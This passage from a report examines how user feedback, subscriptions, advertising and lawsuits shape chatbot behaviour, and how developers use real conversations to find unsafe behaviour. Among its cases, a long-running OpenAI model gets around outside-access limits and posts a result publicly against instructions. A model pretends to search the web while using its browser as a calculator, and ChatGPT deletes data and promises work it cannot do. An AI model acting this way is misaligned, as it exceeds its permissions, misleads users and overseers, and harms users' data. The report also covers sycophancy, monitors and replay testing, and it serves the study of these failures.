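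The protest was user feedback from a self-selected group. People who preferred GPT-5, or had not noticed the change, had no reason to write. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed objections. The company reported in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Demand for the model had clearly become small, though the figure understates its popularity if it counts everyone who used ChatGPT, because only subscribers could select GPT-4o.

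In less than four months of 2025, OpenAI faced complaints first for flattering its users and then for withdrawing a flattering model. The later complaints came from people willing to pay $20 a month or more, which may explain why OpenAI relented within a day.

### When income depends on use

A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to reward whatever brings them back. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because they predicted which users would come back.

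Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, had tried more directly to increase use. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on labels taken automatically from users' behaviour, to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

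Those effects are far larger than Meta's or Cursor's, although the starting point was GPT-J, a weak 6-billion-parameter model. The app's purpose was entertainment, so a longer conversation was arguably a better one. The same reward would suit a general assistant badly, since someone asking how to reset a router wants to finish quickly.

OpenAI rejected this kind of target before it had any advertising. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more whether people left having done what they came for. It also wrote there that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent because people may come back after a quick, correct answer. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also expected to return to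 the chatbot that told them they were right.

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. It had published its rules the month before in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence answers. It also said it would not show conversations to advertisers, place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health, or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

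These rules deal well with the most obvious abuse, paid recommendations. A subtler risk is that a team with an advertising target, choosing between two versions of a model, will favour the one that brings people back more often. Such choices could shape ChatGPT even if time spent were never part of the reward. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI weighs return visits in these decisions, so for now they have to trust it to follow its policy. Advertising does create an incentive to optimise for engagement, as Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) when it announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements, though as a competitor it had an interest in making that argument.

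### Does paying change the incentive?

Charging users a flat subscription fee weakens a company's incentive to prolong conversations more than its incentive to please. If each answer costs the company one cent in computing and brings in an average of two cents from advertisements, a free user who asks 100 more questions earns it an extra dollar, while a subscriber who does the same costs it a dollar. The company would rather give the subscriber a good answer quickly, but it also needs the subscriber to renew, and renewal depends partly on satisfaction, whether or not the answers were sound.

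| Source of income | Effect of more use on income | What keeps the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Rises with each visit | Habit and enjoyment |
| Flat subscription | None until renewal, while costs rise | Satisfaction over the month |
| Business contract, fee per employee | None until renewal, while costs rise | Results that the employer can measure |
| Business contract, fee by volume | Rises with each task and each extra step | Results compared with their cost |

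The GPT-4o protest shows the limits of subscriptions, because the people who got the model back were the paying users. Charging by volume creates a different temptation, because the supplier earns more when an agent takes 40 steps than when it takes 20. Semafor describes such an arrangement at Cursor, which charged programmers a monthly fee but paid OpenAI and Anthropic for the computing its customers used. Competition limits this temptation, and Semafor saw the rising price of Claude Code as an opening for Grok.

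Business customers are better placed than individual users to reward correct work. An employer can give two assistants the same 200 tickets and count how many each resolves, and the person who signs the contract is usually not the user the assistant flatters. Grok's history fits this. Bloomberg noted that Musk's AI company had limited business adoption before the Cursor deal, although well over 100 million people a month were using Grok's features. Grok's weakness at coding was probably one reason, but its controversies may also have put businesses off.

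The largest developers' default terms exclude most business customers from the training data, so these customers influence models mainly through what they buy. A developer that wants their contracts will build tests of correct work and train its models to do well on them, while thumbs ratings still come mostly from individuals.

### Lawsuits and reputation

Unlike user ratings, lawsuits can penalize a company for harm that users approved of at the time. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It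 responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

These are allegations, and a court may find OpenAI not liable. Even so, the suits give companies a reason to put less weight on user approval. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, the company may gain a thumbs-up and a renewed $20 subscription, but it now also risks state penalties and a public trial.

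The deterrent is strongest for severe and visible harm, and a company can respond to it without changing the reward. It might verify ages, add warnings or send conversations about suicide to a more cautious model. These steps could protect people but leave everyday flattery unchanged. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot approved of an unkind message will probably never connect the two, let alone sue. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require audits of sycophancy before release. An audit would count small harms that no single user has reason to report, though a company could train its model to pass it.

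Damage to its reputation pushes a company to fix a fault faster than lawsuits do, but only if people notice the fault. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was crude enough to be obvious. A model that flattered more skilfully would attract fewer complaints and perhaps better reviews.

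## Does feedback from users help developers find unsafe behaviour?

Feedback from users helps developers find unsafe behaviour that users can see and dislike. It is much less useful for finding unsafe behaviour that users like or can't see. Developers can find more of this behaviour by examining the conversations, as long as they don't treat a user's approval as proof that an answer was safe.

### The argument for gradual deployment

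OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared by March 2025, argues that releasing models to the public helps make later models safer. OpenAI now thinks AI improves step by step, so a developer can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It calls this practice iterative deployment and says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The document contrasts this with the view that AI will jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a developer can only practise for the jump by treating each system with more caution than its apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

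The argument that user feedback helps developers find unsafe behaviour holds only if real use reveals faults that tests miss, and developers can see those faults and fix them in time. Each model must also be similar enough to the last for the lessons from one to apply to the next.

### Faults that tests miss

There is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. One reason is that models can usually tell tests from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a customer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

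A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it is used through a chat interface or an API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some held through the chat interface that ordinary people use and others through the API that automated tests use. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation for faults such as sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions. The results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API. The sample is small, but it suggests that testing a model through the API can mislead developers about how it behaves in the chat interface.

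OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got around limits on outside access and posted a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this tendency.

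OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged the remaining incidents low in severity and restored limited access.

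This case strongly supports testing a model in real use, but only weakly supports releasing it to the public, because the users were employees and OpenAI was monitoring the model. It also casts doubt on the assumption that lessons from one model apply to the next, since OpenAI had learned from models that gave up and the next model didn't give up. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, had told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often, with minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ too much from its old ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

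### Which faults come to light

Users exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days. It was obvious, affected people everywhere at once, and bothered many of them enough that they complained. But the update had done well in the A/B test, so ratings alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

Faults that please users can last much longer. Among the conversations that Claude's users rated, the share with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the models changed, users came to trust them more, or different people began to give feedback. Users rated such conversations above average, so a developer watching only the thumbs ratings would have had little reason to investigate.

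If a model treats only a few susceptible people badly, as in the simulations of targeted manipulation, its average rating would hardly change. Other faults are invisible to users. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The user got an answer and had no reason to complain about how the model produced it.

Developers can find some of these faults by looking for subtler signs than complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening, then assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

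In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours.

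More capable models did this job better. OpenAI tested three models on a mix of real conversations and conversations in which people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. GPT-5 found more of the problems than the older o3 and o1, raised fewer false alarms, and gave severity scores closer to those of human experts.

OpenAI uses a user's worsening mood only to decide where to look for unsafe behaviour. It does not train ChatGPT to keep users cheerful, because that would reward approval again. But a search that starts from unhappy users misses contented users whose false beliefs ChatGPT has confirmed.

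### Reversing a fault in time

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The update had encouraged impulsive decisions, and withdrawing it could not undo anything users had already done on its advice.

The long-running model's public post is a small example of the same problem. The post contained a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI closed it quickly, but participants in a public contest had already seen it, and six later records in the contest cited it. That did no obvious harm, but if the post had contained a customer's private data, participants would have seen that too before OpenAI closed it.

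OpenAI accepts that gradual deployment has limits. In its 2025 statement, it said that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and that it might then test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The 2026 account emphasises limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause more than the 2025 statement did. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on the public to discover the worst faults.

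### Training classifiers to detect misuse

Developers can also use conversations to improve safety without rewarding answers that users liked. When Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats in August 2025, it said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

False alarms are a serious problem because misuse is rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If better training cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about one flag in 12 is correct. To achieve this, the developer needs many harmless examples that look suspicious, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons, and real users supply a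 wide variety of them.

The flagged conversations that Anthropic can use to improve its classifiers without general permission include false alarms, so they can help reduce such errors, but they leave out misuse that the current system failed to flag. Anthropic has to look for that misuse in other conversations, which is a good safety reason to want them. It has not published figures for how much the new data improved its classifiers.

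### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people showed signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of such conversations, asked mental health experts to review them, and used the definitions to measure live traffic. It then trained GPT-5 to respond better.

The table shows how common the signs were and how much the rate of undesired answers fell. OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version on live traffic, and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

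| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about this time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people. The estimates are uncertain. OpenAI compares detecting these cases to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Some people are also counted in more than one row.

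The clinicians' verdicts are the best evidence of improvement because they were more independent than OpenAI's automated test, which measures how well answers follow the company's own definitions. Those definitions also guided the training. On the automated test for psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92%. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so they could still disagree about the answers of a model that scored perfectly on the automated test.

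OpenAI could make these estimates because it judged the conversations by clinical criteria. Thumbs ratings could hardly have produced them, since someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees.

### Replaying old conversations on a new model

Developers can use old conversations to test a new model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 then checked the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about the model's use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad answers to predict how often the model would behave badly after release.

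The replay test used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a behaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven. The replayed conversations also looked real, as GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

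Replay was less successful at forecasting exact rates. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer than a no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, which is little better than chance. It did better when the rate changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Its forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories with such a change.

The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues found that a replay would have revealed this behaviour, then new, before GPT-5.1 was released. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live product, so better engineering might correct it.

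Replay can find faults that please users or affect only a few of them, because a grader checks the answers whether or not anyone complained. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, a random sample of 1.3 million conversations should include about 26,000 with those users. The grader still has to recognise the manipulation, which was difficult for the filters in earlier experiments.

Very rare failures are likely to escape. If a failure occurs once in every q conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of n is

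1 − (1 − 1/q)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Old conversations also don't trigger the risks that come with a new ability, because nobody had asked for things the old model couldn't do.

Testing agents is also difficult because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using records of past responses and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A judging model then compared a real session with a simulated one and chose which was real. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the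 time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had neither the records nor the code.

The method depends on users' permission. OpenAI replayed only chats from people who allowed training, removed identifying details automatically, and left out chats from business customers, chats through the API, and chats with attached files. Outside researchers can use public chats instead, but the predictions are less accurate. Using public WildChat data, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Their estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 using recent private data.

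### Analysing chats without reading them

Anthropic's Clio tool uses AI models to summarise conversations and group them into patterns, so staff can study how people use Claude without reading the raw chats. This protects privacy better than human review, although software still processes every conversation.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how such an analysis can lead to a change in training. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from distinct users, and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not.

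Anthropic focused on conversations about relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It identified ways people put pressure on Claude, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial scenarios. In training, Claude gave two answers to each scenario. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles, so users' approval did not determine the reward.

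To test the result, the researchers used real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier answers itself, which makes it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic had changed many things between the two models, so it does not claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement. The feedback button was still useful, because users who shared conversations through it gave Anthropic permission to use difficult real cases.

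### Contractors who read users' chats

Some judgements are hard to automate, so developers also pay people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to grade answers to real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt and sometimes the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese account of the report in Báo Gia Lai, gives the rating scale as 1 to 7.

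Humans reportedly read ChatGPT transcripts partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but must not claim experience as a chef.

Contractors can correct for users' tendency to rate flattering answers highly, because the flattery is not aimed at them. They also see what people really ask, which is often vaguer and more personal than prompts written for a test. But they have to guess what the user wanted, and they rarely learn what happened next. Project Lily's contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, so their grades are better evidence about tone than about accuracy. One contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

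Some contractors grade answers badly. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several lost their jobs for using AI to do their grading. This matters because an AI grader can have its own bias towards agreement. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times Australia) adds that one person who had trained models for several firms sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose.

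Letting contractors read users' chats reduces privacy considerably. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI filters personal information out of the chats, but it acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some prompts come with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include where they live. The summary helps the contractor judge whether an answer suits the user, but it also makes the user easier to identify. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret, so they evidently did not expect a stranger to read it.

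OpenAI users who opt out of training also opt out of human review of their chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, for users who have allowed it to train on their data. Asking separately for permission to show chats to a person would be more honest about what users are agreeing to, but developers would probably get fewer conversations about illness, grief and debt, where good grading matters most.

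### Has learning from human feedback made AI safer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind much of this training, began partly as safety research, and its founders and critics disagree about whether it has helped. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team that trained the summarising model of 2020, defended the early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build simple solutions before they can study how those fail, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge difficult work, use the same components.

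The main objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of overall progress. Slowing AI by keeping it less useful could also backfire, because people would underestimate the technology for longer and then catch up abruptly. That would leave less time to study systems that are close to dangerous, and Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen during that time.

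Others worried that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic failures, such as models misleading their overseers, easier to produce and study. He accepted that most of the case for RLHF would fail if the whole approach could not work for more capable systems, but considered it an open question whether it could.

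Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this defence in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models and was the main reason for ChatGPT's success. In his view, that success had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

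Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the estimates than about the conclusions. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka considered the $10 billion several times as harmful as most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI.

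Some of the evidence favours Habryka. In the 2020 experiment with summaries, imitation worked less well than human feedback, even in a much larger model. Later, Wen and colleagues used RLHF to show how a trained model can mislead the people judging it, which supports Christiano's claim that the method would help people study its failures. But that experiment needed only small models and paid raters, so it supports research on RLHF more than its use in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

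Christiano also warned against assuming that all progress on RLHF is progress on safety, and wrote that research should address important failures. Replaying conversations to find deception more clearly addresses such a failure than adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a reward does.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka appears to have published a revised estimate in 2025 or 2026. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to training, although developers now also use artificial data based on written principles. In the related dispute over gradual deployment, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of deploying gradually. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, had praised the clarity of the company's 2025 statement but strongly disagreed with several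 of its main assumptions.
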